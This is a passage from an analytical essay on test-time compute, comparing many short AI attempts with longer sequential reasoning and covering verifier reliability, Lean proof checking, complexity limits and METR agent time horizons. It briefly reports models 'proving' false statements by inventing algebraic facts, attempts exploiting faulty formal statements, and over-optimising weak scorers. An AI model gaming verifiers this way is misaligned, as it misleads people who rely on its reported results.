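| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +41.7 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +21.7 |

So over-optimisation is a risk with a weak scorer, but it isn't inevitable. Huang and colleagues also propose a "pessimistic" selection method, which caps how far a high score can raise an answer's probability above the model's own. It turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, which is within the margin of error of zero. However, the cap also limits the chance of selecting a rare right answer. If it allows a factor of 1,000, a right answer with a p of one in a million can reach a probability of only about one in a thousand.

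### Votes, judges and tests

Majority voting needs no verifier, but because it picks the most common answer, it is nearly useless for finding correct answers that rarely appear. In Iyengar's analysis of one small Llama model on MATH, voting accuracy stalled near 43% although coverage reached 98%.

Another option is to ask a model to judge each answer. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on a larger Llama model's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. Asking more judges hardly helped, because they made the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, compared with about 15% if their errors had been independent. The majority verdict of nine calls accepted 96% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the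 majority of nine calls did reject more wrong answers, and with 64 attempts it raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

Judging whole proofs is harder than judging final answers. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, 2026) planted errors in solutions to the 2025 US olympiad and had 20 models grade them. None of the models agreed with the expert grades as closely as two human graders agreed with each other. Grayzel (*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, 2026) found that when three cheap judges all had to approve a proof, about 86% of the proofs they passed were correct. Those judges had a correct reference proof and a marking scheme, neither of which exists for an open problem. *LemmaBench* (2026) reports that when a model judged proofs of research-level lemmas, human experts confirmed 67% to 83% of those it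 accepted.

The share of accepted proofs that are correct depends on how many of the proofs being judged are correct. If a judge accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, and half the proofs it sees are correct, then 90% of those it accepts are correct. If only one proof in a thousand is correct, that share falls to about 1%. Judges can also miss obvious errors. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes a false statement that models "proved" by inventing algebraic facts, and nearly every leading judge gave these proofs 0.9 out of 1.

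Several methods from 2026 compare candidates with each other. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a score given to an answer in isolation has no fixed scale, so plausible wrong answers often score too high. Their method has the model compare answers two at a time in a tournament that matches answers with similar records. This improved accuracy by up to 10% over scoring answers separately. They also tested a rival method, in which the model repeatedly merges several answers with the aim of producing a better one, and found that it gradually lost correct answers from the pool.

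Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small verifier that reads the model's internal representations of all the candidate answers at once. With 64 attempts, it reached 58.7% on AMC12, an American maths competition, against 55.2% for the best alternative. Its advantage was clear only with 16 or more attempts. These gains are useful for choosing among dozens of answers, but they are far from showing that a verifier can pick one right answer out of a million.

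For code, test quality varies widely. Developers write tests for the errors they expect, and *SWE-ABS* (2026) lists two common gaps: code that the tests never run and behaviour they check only superficially. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an adversarial auditor wrote new tests for patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs. The new tests showed that 26.8% of those patches behaved wrongly. Brown and colleagues relied on a benchmark's own tests to decide when repeated attempts had fixed a bug, so their coverage figures for software are probably somewhat too high. Programming contests have stricter tests because the organisers design them to break wrong solutions. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) cites error rates of 1.85% and 6.5% in two samples of programs that passed such tests.

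### What Lean guarantees

Lean comes closest to an f of zero. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed rules, and it can list every axiom the proof uses. Stroebl and colleagues therefore classify proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers. Once people have settled on a formal statement, they can try to prove it a million times and rely on the first proof that passes.

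Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One natural Lean version omits the condition that the set is nonempty. Lean accepts this version as well-formed, but it is false because an empty set has no point at which the function could reach a maximum. A system told to prove or refute this version would refute it at once, but the refutation would provide no information about the intended theorem.

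Some errors in formal statements come from Lean's conventions. Its natural numbers start at 0, and a subtraction that would go below 0 returns 0, so 2 − 5 equals 0 and (2 − 5) + 5 equals 5. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, attributes 103 of the faulty statements it counted, or 35%, to misunderstandings of this kind. Sometimes the source itself is wrong. The published wording of Erdős Problem 728 was clearly not what the problem's author had meant, so even a perfect translation would have stated the wrong problem.

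Such mistakes are common when models do the translating. *The Faithfulness Gap* found that 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites an earlier project that rejected 60.7% of its syntactically valid statements because they did not match the original. Automatic comparison is difficult, partly because one theorem can have several faithful versions. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) evaluates translations of 227 textbook statements without an official Lean version to compare them with. It flags 18 of the original statements as false as written or missing context.

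A wrong statement undermines every attempt, and more attempts make it more likely that one will exploit the mistake, because doing so is often easier than solving the real problem. But people have to check the statement and its definitions only once per problem, which is far more manageable than reading 10,000 proofs.

### Isn't checking easier than finding?

Defenders of parallel sampling can reply that checking an answer is usually much easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, however long they took to find. A completed sudoku, a counterexample that a computer can test, and a formal proof are also easier to check than to find.

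Checking fails when an answer doesn't include evidence that it is correct. If the answer to a competition problem is the number 601, checking it without an answer key may mean solving the problem again. Checking also fails for claims about infinitely many cases, such as that a program works on every possible input. *Grading the Graders* (2026) notes that testing a sample of cases can disprove such a claim but can never certify that it is true. In laboratory science, checking an idea may take longer than coming up with it.

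Another mistake in the reply is to conflate how much work a check takes with how reliable it is. A check can take a hundredth of the work of an attempt and still accept one wrong answer in a hundred, which is far too many when p is one in a million.

The best evidence that models can check their own work comes from *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025). In it, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each problem and then checked each solution up to 50 times. Every check began by rewriting the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, which makes gaps easier to see. When the top candidates had close scores but different answers, the model compared them directly.

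On 15 AIME problems, a single attempt at each solved one problem, and majority voting over 200 attempts at each solved four. At least one of the 200 attempts was right on 11 problems, and self-checking picked the right answer on eight of them. On one of these problems, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the same wrong answer and only one gave the right answer. Self-checking gave the right solution a score of 98%, against 76% for the highest-scoring wrong one.

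They also found that the model chose more accurately when it had more solutions to choose from, even counting only problems where at least one solution was right. They call this implicit scaling. A larger pool is more likely to contain a right solution that is also clearly written, and so easier to recognise. This is the reverse of over-optimisation. Which of the two a scorer shows depends on whether its very highest scores go mostly to right or wrong answers, and this can vary widely. In Iyengar's analysis of another scorer, which combines many weak verifiers, the top-scoring answer was right about 90% of the time on MATH-500 but only about 43% of the time on GPQA, where a single call to a model judge did better.

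Zhao and colleagues' results come from 2024 models and a single run on few problems, and the rarest answer they recovered appeared once in 200 attempts. The full procedure would have cost about $650 per AIME problem, though a cheaper model for the checks could cut this to about $12. Models were much worse at checking without special prompting. On a set of difficult cases left over from the experiments, GPT-4o flagged 31% of wrong answers, while o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, flagged 69%.

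### Errors in work that builds on itself

Long work on one problem also depends on the verifier, because a wrong result accepted at one step becomes a premise for the next. *NOVA* (2026) shows that when systems keep accepted results and use them to generate new ones, errors accumulate and make similar errors more likely.

In the invented ten-step problem from earlier, each attempt at a step had a 1 in 20 chance of being right. If a verifier accepts every correct step and has an f of 0.01, each accepted step has an 84% chance of being right, but the chance that all ten are right is only 18%. With an f of 0.001, the chance that all ten are right rises to 83%. An attempt at all ten steps without checks in between would be right about once in ten trillion tries, so a verifier that checked only the final answer would need an f below one in ten trillion to be useful. Checking each step therefore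 works with a far less reliable verifier, provided that the problem has intermediate steps that somebody can check.

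## Are there problems that no feasible number of short attempts can solve?

Checking steps along the way keeps errors out of a chain of work and reduces the number of tries needed to complete it, sometimes by a factor of many millions.

Suppose a solution needs m steps in a row, and a worker who has all the earlier steps finds the next one with probability q per trial. An attempt that tries each step once succeeds with probability q^m, so one success takes q^(−m) attempts on average. If somebody can check each step and keep the correct ones, every new trial starts from the last correct step. Each step then takes 1/q trials on average, and the whole solution takes m/q. With q = 0.1 and m = 10, a success takes an average of ten billion full attempts without checking, but only 100 single-step trials with it.

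A combination lock with ten dials of ten digits works the same way. It has ten billion combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a hundred turns are always enough.

Parallel attempts still help within each step, as they did for the team that pooled its notes. If fifty workers try the current step at once, each round succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%, so ten rounds complete the chain about 95% of the time. A single worker would need about 150 trials, one after another, for the same chance. Adding more workers to the fifty doesn't reduce the number of rounds below ten.

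### Checks and the length of an attempt

The number of attempts needed depends on how often the work can be checked. If a check is possible only after every j steps, the chain takes about (m/j) × q^(−j) attempts, each j steps long. The ten-step chain takes 500 attempts with a check after every two steps, and 200,000 with a check after every five. If only the finished answer can be checked, it again takes ten billion.

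In that last case, continuous work does no better than separate attempts, because a worker who can't tell which steps to keep spends the 1,000 hours making one full attempt after another. Continuous work has an advantage in this calculation only when the worker can recognise partial progress.

Even when every step can be checked, an attempt can be too short to benefit from checking. In the table, each attempt at the ten-step chain checks its own steps and retries the ones that fail, but must stop after a fixed number of trials.

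| Trials allowed per attempt | Chance of completing all ten steps | Average number of attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 20 | 1 in 140,000 | 140,000 |
| 50 | 2.5% | 41 |
| 100 | 55% | 2 |

Lengthening each attempt from 10 trials to 20 cuts the number of attempts needed by a factor of about 70,000. Once an attempt is long enough to succeed about half the time, a few more attempts make success nearly certain.

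### Limits on working in parallel

Gene Amdahl described the basic limit on parallel work in 1967. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence and N workers share the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/N}$$

If a tenth of the job is sequential, 1,000 workers finish it 9.9 times faster, and a million workers still don't reach ten times. These figures leave out the time spent on coordination, which also limits teams of human researchers. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) cites this rule, Amdahl's law, as a hard upper bound on what parallelism can gain. The law is arithmetic, so no later discovery can overturn it, but it assumes that the job stays the same size. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs, in which the sequential part is often a smaller share.

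Amdahl's law takes s as given, but a conjecture in complexity theory bears on whether a cleverer method could make s smaller. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NC contains the problems that can be solved in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of that length, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length itself. Adding a million numbers is in NC, because processors can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds.

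Every problem in NC is also in P. Most theorists believe that some problems in P are not in NC, which would mean that no feasible number of processors could greatly shorten the time needed to solve them. The best candidates are the "P-complete" problems, because a fast parallel method for any one of them would give one for every problem in P. An example is predicting certain cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that are each on or off, and a fixed rule computes each new row from the one before. For some rules, nobody knows a way to find the thousandth row that is much faster than computing the 999 before it.

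Liu and colleagues assume the conjecture, which they state for the class TC, which is the same as NC. It is widely believed but unproven, and the main evidence for it is that people have failed for decades to find fast parallel methods. That kind of evidence is weaker in December 2026 than it was in 2025, because models have since settled many questions that people had failed to answer for just as long.

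But even a proof that P equals NC would not show that independent short attempts can replace long work. The processors in NC exchange results in every round, as in the addition example, so the conjecture is about the limits of coordinated parallel work, which can do more than isolated short attempts.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues argue that this theory applies to much of what people want from AI. They hypothesize that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and modelling physical systems, requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computing. They conjecture that answering mathematical questions is inherently serial in this sense.

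In principle, one can build a computer out of billiard balls that bounce off walls and each other. Predicting where the balls end up is then as hard as predicting what an arbitrary computer will output, and if the conjecture is right, there is no general shortcut for either.

They also describe a video model that predicts the next frame. If the model keeps track of every object, the prediction takes one more step of physics. If it loses track of an object that has moved out of view, it has to replay everything since the last reliable observation. A fresh attempt at a long problem always has to redo the earlier steps in the same way, because it starts without their results.

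The evidence Liu and colleagues give for the hypothesis has limits, several of which they state themselves. The results concern the worst case, so a parallel method might still solve most instances that arise in practice. An approximate answer may also be good enough and much easier to compute in parallel. And for problems harder than P, the main difficulty is the amount of computation, not the order in which it must be done. Searching for a proof of a given length is plausibly such a problem. The number of candidates is astronomical, but each is quick to check, and different machines can search different parts of the space without communicating. So the hypothesis may apply better to executing a known method than to discovering a new one.

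### Why longer reasoning makes a transformer more powerful

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many operations in parallel, but the layers run one after another, so a model with 100 layers has about 100 sequential stages per token no matter how long the problem is. The August 2026 survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* notes that essentially all known results place transformers that answer immediately inside TC⁰, the class of problems that moderately sized circuits of fixed depth can solve.

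A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, raises this limit because the model reads back what it has written. A thousand tokens of reasoning give it a thousand sequential passes through its layers. The usual proofs have the transformer simulate a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The tokens record the machine's moves, and the transformer adds up the earlier moves to find the machine's position on the tape.

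Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* how the gain depends on the length of the chain. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of reasoning steps can grow polynomially with the input's length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) adds that T reasoning tokens are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates, as long as T grows at most polynomially.

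These theorems assume a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, as in real models. For transformers with very coarse arithmetic, the 2024 paper proves that longer reasoning lets them solve more problems. For more precise ones, the result depends on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ doesn't already contain the harder problems. The theorems describe what a transformer could do with ideal weights, and training may not find them.

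### One long chain against many short ones

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri et al., 2025) tests whether many short chains of thought can replace a long one. The model receives a shuffled list of links between numbered points, a starting point and two possible targets. It has to name the only target that connects to the start. Coverage is nearly useless as a measure here because blind guessing soon produces the right answer, and the difficulty is in knowing which answer to trust.

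The paper's first theorem shows that a single chain can solve every case if its length grows as a fixed power of the number of points, because it then has room to search the whole network. A majority vote over many fixed-length chains does hardly better than a coin toss on large networks, even if the number of chains also grows as a fixed power of the number of points, because both a fixed-length chain and the vote count stay within TC⁰.

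The proof assumes that TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem that a computer can solve with very little memory. Like the conjecture that P is larger than NC, this assumption is believed but unproven, and a proof of that conjecture would not establish it. The theorem covers only chains whose length stays the same as the network grows, so it doesn't apply to a chain that is, say, half as long as it needs to be.

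To study chains of intermediate length, Mirtaheri and colleagues used a simplified model of reasoning in which each step looks up the neighbours of one point already reached. They applied it to "bridge" networks, in which two routes lead from each of d junctions to the next, one with l links and the other with 2l. Nothing at a junction shows which route is shorter. Choosing at random takes 1.5 × l × d links on average, so a run whose lookup budget is a fixed percentage below that succeeds only with unusually lucky choices. Its advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially with d, and a majority vote needs exponentially many such runs to compensate. A single run with slightly more than 2 × l × d lookups nearly always succeeds, so increasing the budget by about a third can replace an exponential number of runs.

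This result needs no conjecture from complexity theory, but it does assume that transformers reason by looking up one neighbourhood at a time. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct theoretical support for that. Their experiments do fit it, though. They trained small four-layer transformers on bridge networks, teaching one version to write only the shortest path and another to write out a full search with its wrong turns. On five-stage networks, the version that searched always found a valid route, whereas the shortest-path version scored 0.0%. That version could not tell the routes apart at a junction, and its success rate on networks with d stages followed the formula for random choices:

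$$p=\frac{1}{3\times 4^{\,d-1}}$$

When the shortest-path model made many attempts and a checker picked out any valid route, its accuracy rose as the pass@k formula predicts for independent attempts. For five stages, p is 1 in 768, so by the 3/p rule about 2,300 short chains would give a 95% chance of finding the route. Many people could run that many. Ten stages would take about 2.4 million chains, and twenty would take about 2.5 trillion. Exponential growth eventually puts a problem out of reach of short attempts, but the theorem alone doesn't show whether a particular problem is large enough for that.

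Three open models with 32 billion parameters behaved similarly on a two-stage network. They needed roughly a thousand tokens of reasoning to do noticeably better than guessing, partly because they used many tokens to describe their plan. Voting over several attempts helped only after that point. Mirtaheri and colleagues conclude that once attempts reach a certain length, making more of them can be a more efficient use of compute than making them longer, and that the best mixture probably depends on the problem. Comparisons at equal compute on ordinary benchmarks are also less one-sided than the theorem.

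Another of their experiments used parallel sampling to train a model to write longer chains. They took a model that had learned to write direct paths, had it attempt 500,000 examples at a time, and trained it further on its chains that passed the check. After four rounds, it wrote valid routes for 92% of three-stage networks, up from 21%, and its successful chains were longer. Some early attempts had recovered from a wrong turn by chance, and training made such recoveries common. The attempts were independent, but each round of training built on the last.

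### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The same question arises for real tasks. The research organisation METR measures agents by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent completes half the time. METR leaves out tasks that people could easily divide among themselves, so solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task. Debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new problem can be a long task by this measure.

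Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If its horizon is H, its chance of completing a task of length T is then

$$2^{-T/H}$$

An agent's success rate falls with task length like radioactive decay, halving with each additional half-life of work. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, its half-life is one day, and it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. A task ten half-lives long has a success rate of 1 in 1,024, so one success takes about 1,000 attempts. A task twenty half-lives long takes about a million. If somebody could divide the ten-half-life task into ten parts of one half-life each and check every part, about 20 short runs would be enough.

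Ord's evidence was that exponential curves fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curves. A constant half-life also implies that the task length an agent completes 80% of the time (its 80% horizon) is about a third of the length it completes 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that models' 80% horizons were a quarter to a sixth of their 50% horizons, which fits a constant half-life less well. People didn't fit one either. They completed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant half-life would imply that they completed about 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

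Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which can be written as 2^(−(T/H)^k). Setting k = 1 gives Ord's model, and k < 1 means that the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. The fitted k was below 1 for every AI model and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026) that agents probably don't have a constant half-life and that their values of k cluster around 0.6.

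The number of tries needed depends heavily on the choice of curve. The table shows the average number of tries per success, assuming all tasks of a given length are equally hard. METR's curve is log-logistic, and the slope of 0.8 used here is only illustrative.

| Task length | Constant half-life | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 horizons | 1,024 | 16 | 7 |
| 20 horizons | 1 million | 66 | 12 |
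| 100 horizons | more than 10^30 | 59,000 | 41 |

Hamilton found that the Weibull and log-logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, because they nearly coincide where most of the data lie. So the data can't show whether a task a hundred times as long as a model's time horizon would take dozens of tries or tens of thousands.

### Retries that repeat the same result

All three columns probably make retries look more effective than they are, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. METR reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that an agent's repeated runs on a task in METR's data all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if only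 task length mattered. As with benchmark problems, retrying works well if an agent has a 6% chance on every long task, but is useless if it always completes the same 6% and fails the rest.

Differences in difficulty also undermine the argument that persuaded Ord. Suppose every task has a constant risk of failure per minute, but the risk is higher for some tasks than for others. Nearly all the agent's successes on long tasks will then come from the safer ones, so the combined success curve will flatten just as it would if the risk fell during each task. Ord noted this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026, not the Zhao of *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*) proves that no log-logistic or Weibull success curve, however precisely measured, can rule out a risk that rises during a task.

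Repeated runs of a task can help show whether the risk of failure per minute is constant. If it is, succeeding twice on one task is as hard as succeeding once on a task twice as long. Zhao compared how often models did each. In the older of METR's two public data sets, succeeding twice on one task was easier for all five of the strongest models, which suggests that the risk rises during a task, as it would if errors compounded. In the newer set, this held for three of the five models that allowed the same comparison. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, it held for none of ten models.

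All these results assume that a long task is like a short one continued for longer. We can't test that with this data because each task has only one length. The same pattern would appear if longer tasks were disproportionately harder for agents from the start. Either way, retries help less than the average curve suggests. At the horizon, a second try would raise the chance of at least one success from 50% to 75% if all tasks were equally hard. In Zhao's illustrative curves, it raises the chance to only about 64% with a constant risk and 57% with a rising one (k = 2).

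Horizons have also grown much longer since Ord's first analysis. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in this update, models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A task ten horizons long would now take a person about ten weeks. If the trend continues, it will be within the horizon in about a year, so for many tasks of that size, waiting for a better model may be more practical than a thousand retries.

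### Long proofs with few hard steps

In the step-chain calculation, the number of independent attempts a proof needs grows exponentially with the number of steps, but only the uncertain steps contribute to that growth. Suppose a proof has 200 steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about once in seven. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore turn a problem that needs stepwise checking into one that a handful of separate attempts will solve.

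A long proof may also have a short key idea. Suppose the 200 steps are routine for the model, which gets each one right 99.5% of the time, and they follow from one idea that it has once in 10,000 attempts. A complete attempt then succeeds about once in 27,000 tries, which takes a lot of compute but is feasible. The length of the proof multiplies the number of attempts needed by less than three.

Mathematicians don't always have to work out the steps of a proof in order, either. If step nine uses the result of step eight, they can assume that result, work on step nine first, and prove step eight later. Formal proofs make this easy, since the proof assistant Lean lets people leave a gap and fill it in afterwards. Once somebody has written down ten intermediate statements, ten groups can work on them at the same time. Finding out which statements to aim for is the sequential part. This approach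 doesn't work for a cellular automaton, because starting from its thousandth row would require guessing that row, which is about as unlikely to succeed as guessing a long password. Much experimental science is closer to the automaton, since people often can't choose the next experiment until they have seen the result of the last.

Some mathematical problems probably also can't be solved by any feasible number of short attempts, because an intermediate statement may use a concept that nobody would have thought to define before an earlier result was known. Similarly, Kepler needed his earlier theory to fail before he could arrive at elliptical orbits.

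It is hard to tell in advance whether a problem needs one very unlikely idea or a series of likelier steps. Suppose one problem needs an idea that each attempt has a one in ten billion chance of finding, and another needs ten steps that each have a one in ten chance of success. Independent attempts have the same chance of solving either problem, and a million attempts at either will almost certainly fail. But if each step can be checked, the second problem takes about a hundred trials, while the first still takes about ten billion.

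## At equal compute, do many attempts or one longer effort do better?

Researchers have compared separate attempts with a longer, connected effort, using the same model, problems, and amount of compute. The results conflict, and two papers from 2025 give opposite advice.

### An early comparison

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, had a version of Google's PaLM 2 write a fixed number of answers to each of 500 competition maths questions. The model could write the answers independently, in one chain where each answer revised the previous ones, or in several such chains. A trained verifier then chose one answer. Overall, revision narrowly beat independent sampling.

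The best split between parallel attempts and sequential revisions depended on a question's difficulty, which Snell and colleagues measured by how often the model solved it in 2,048 attempts. With 128 answers per question, a single chain of revisions did best on the easier questions, and a mixture of parallel and sequential answers did best on the harder ones. Their explanation is that revision improves an answer that is already nearly right, whereas a fresh attempt may take a different approach. Choosing the mixture to suit the difficulty could beat best-of-n with a quarter of the compute, for example with 64 answers instead of 256. But that saving doesn't count the 2,048 answers per question used to measure difficulty.

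This is weaker evidence than it seems against the common view that hard problems are the ones that need sustained work. "Hard" here meant hard for a 2023 model that struggled with school competitions, and on the hardest questions extra compute of any kind helped very little.

### Two papers with opposite advice

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) tested five open models on two years of AIME problems and on graduate-level science questions from GPQA. Each model wrote three, six or nine chains of reasoning of up to 4,096 tokens each. The chains were either independent or each built on the earlier ones, and a vote chose the final answer. Connected chains did better in 43 of the 45 comparisons, tied in one and lost by half a point in the other. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B, which solved 76.7% of the AIME 2025 problems with six connected chains and 30.0% with six independent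 ones.

Averaged over nine comparisons per model, the advantage was 5 to 8 points for three models, but 21 and 27 points for the two Qwen3 models. The limit on length may explain part of this difference. A model that needs 10,000 tokens to solve a problem reaches the limit in every separate chain, but it can continue its earlier work in connected chains. If that happened, the experiment mainly shows that one effort of 24,576 tokens beats six that are each too short, much as in the graph-connectivity results. It would be weaker evidence about attempts that are long enough to finish.

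The figures are also less reliable than the 95.6% suggests. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so one question changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. For GPT-OSS-20B with six connected chains on AIME 2025, the paper's main comparison reports 60.0%, but none of the seven voting methods in its separate comparison exceeds 50.0%.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, recommend several separate attempts over one long one. They lengthened the thinking of three small reasoning models by adding "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average length grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. Accuracy rose and fell similarly for every combination of model and benchmark. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, a majority vote over independent attempts was up to 22% more accurate than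 one extended attempt.

Ghosal and colleagues argue that forced thinking spreads the model's answers over a wider range. Some spread helps the model reach the right answer when its usual answer is wrong, but too much makes most of its answers wrong. Measurements on the smallest model fit this explanation, since its answers became more varied as the researchers added more "Waits". They therefore call the early gains an illusion, because the reasoning itself has not improved. That seems too strong, since a user who gets correct answers 87% of the time instead of 82% is better off whatever the cause.

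The later fall is more informative, but it comes from an artificial kind of long effort. Once a model has finished a problem, thousands more tokens mostly give it chances to change a right answer. The experiment is a good reason not to lengthen reasoning by force, but it is much weaker evidence about problems on which the model still has useful work to do.

### Why revision stops producing new answers

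Revision can also stall when the model is still wrong. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* tested three methods, each with three models and three sets of maths and game problems. In one, the model criticises its answer and rewrites it. In another, it summarises its work and answers again from the summary. The third, Recursive Self-Aggregation, combines several earlier answers into each new one.

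In 53.8% of runs, the model had entered an "attractor" within four rounds, meaning a set of similar answers that it rarely leaves once it has produced one of them. This is probably because a model tends to reuse reasoning it finds in its prompt. Similarly, a worker with 1,000 hours might settle on a plausible idea in the first hour and spend the rest on it.

Settling is harmless if the answer is right. To estimate how often runs settle on wrong answers they could have avoided, the researchers compared pairs of runs on the same problem that had both ended in attractors. In 15.4% of pairs, exactly one run had settled on wrong answers only. So at least 7.7% of the settled runs were stuck on a wrong answer even though the model could reach a right one. About three quarters of all runs ended in attractors, so escaping the wrong ones could raise accuracy by nearly six percentage points.

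To keep runs from getting stuck, the researchers picked a model at random for each step from a pool of one strong model and two weaker ones, because different models tend to get stuck in different places. This reduced the share of runs that got stuck early by 21.2 percentage points. With a budget of 60 answers, it also solved 3.3 percentage points more problems than independent attempts, counting a problem as solved if any answer was right. With the strong model alone, the sequential methods did not consistently beat independent attempts.

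But mixing models also led runs away from right answers, and a fixed mixture gave lower final accuracy than the strong model alone. Varying the mixture on a schedule raised Recursive Self-Aggregation's final accuracy by about two points on two of the benchmarks. The experiments did not include the strongest models of 2026, which may get stuck less often.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in what they count as a longer effort and in how they choose or score an answer.

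| Study | Longer effort | Choice or scoring of answers | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | Revision by a model trained for it | Trained verifier | A mixture, depending on difficulty |
| Sharma and Chopra | Chains that build on earlier chains | Vote | The longer effort |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Thinking extended by force | One extended answer against a majority vote | Separate attempts |
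| *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* | Three ways of reusing answers | Any right answer counts, on both sides | Neither consistently, until the researchers mixed models |

The scoring rule alone can determine which method appears better. Suppose a model writes ten answers, either in parallel or in sequence, and each has a 30% chance of being right, independently of the others. There is a 97% chance that at least one answer is right, but only a 30% chance that the last one is. If parallel attempts are scored on whether any answer is right and a sequential run only on whether its last answer is right, parallel attempts will appear to have a 67-percentage-point advantage, even though the answers from both methods are equally likely to be right.

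*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) scored its tests of GPT-5.5 in this uneven way. It mainly studied a written set of instructions that the model revised over up to ten rounds, using graded results from similar tasks. On SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark, parallel sampling with perfect selection came within half a point of the revised instructions. On spreadsheet tasks, the instructions raised the score from 50.2% to 85.8%, while parallel sampling scored 31 points lower than the instructions. Repeatedly refining one answer achieved neither gain. The spreadsheet result supports depth in the sense of carrying results forward, but the instructions also drew on graded feedback that the separate attempts never received.

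Revision has another handicap when only the last answer counts, because it can spoil right answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, express this as a simple condition. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision raises accuracy only if

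$$p < \frac{r}{r+d}$$

When Snell and colleagues' model revised its answers, it turned about 38% of the right ones into wrong ones. If it also corrected 20% of the wrong ones (a hypothetical figure), revision would raise accuracy only if fewer than 34% of first answers were right. A verifier that reliably kept the right answers would prevent revision from doing any harm, which is one reason revision looks much better in experiments that choose among all the answers in a chain of revisions.

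Training also matters. *UniT* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that creates and edits images. Before training, the model's images deteriorated over repeated rounds, and it could not check them properly. After training on about 12,000 examples of checking and editing, successive edits did about as well as best-of-n while using 2.5 times less computing. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared strategies on eight open models and found that none was best in every case. The reasoning models it tested fell into "short-horizon" and "long-horizon" types, which differed in how the quality of their reasoning changed with its length and the difficulty of the problem.

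### What counts as equal compute?

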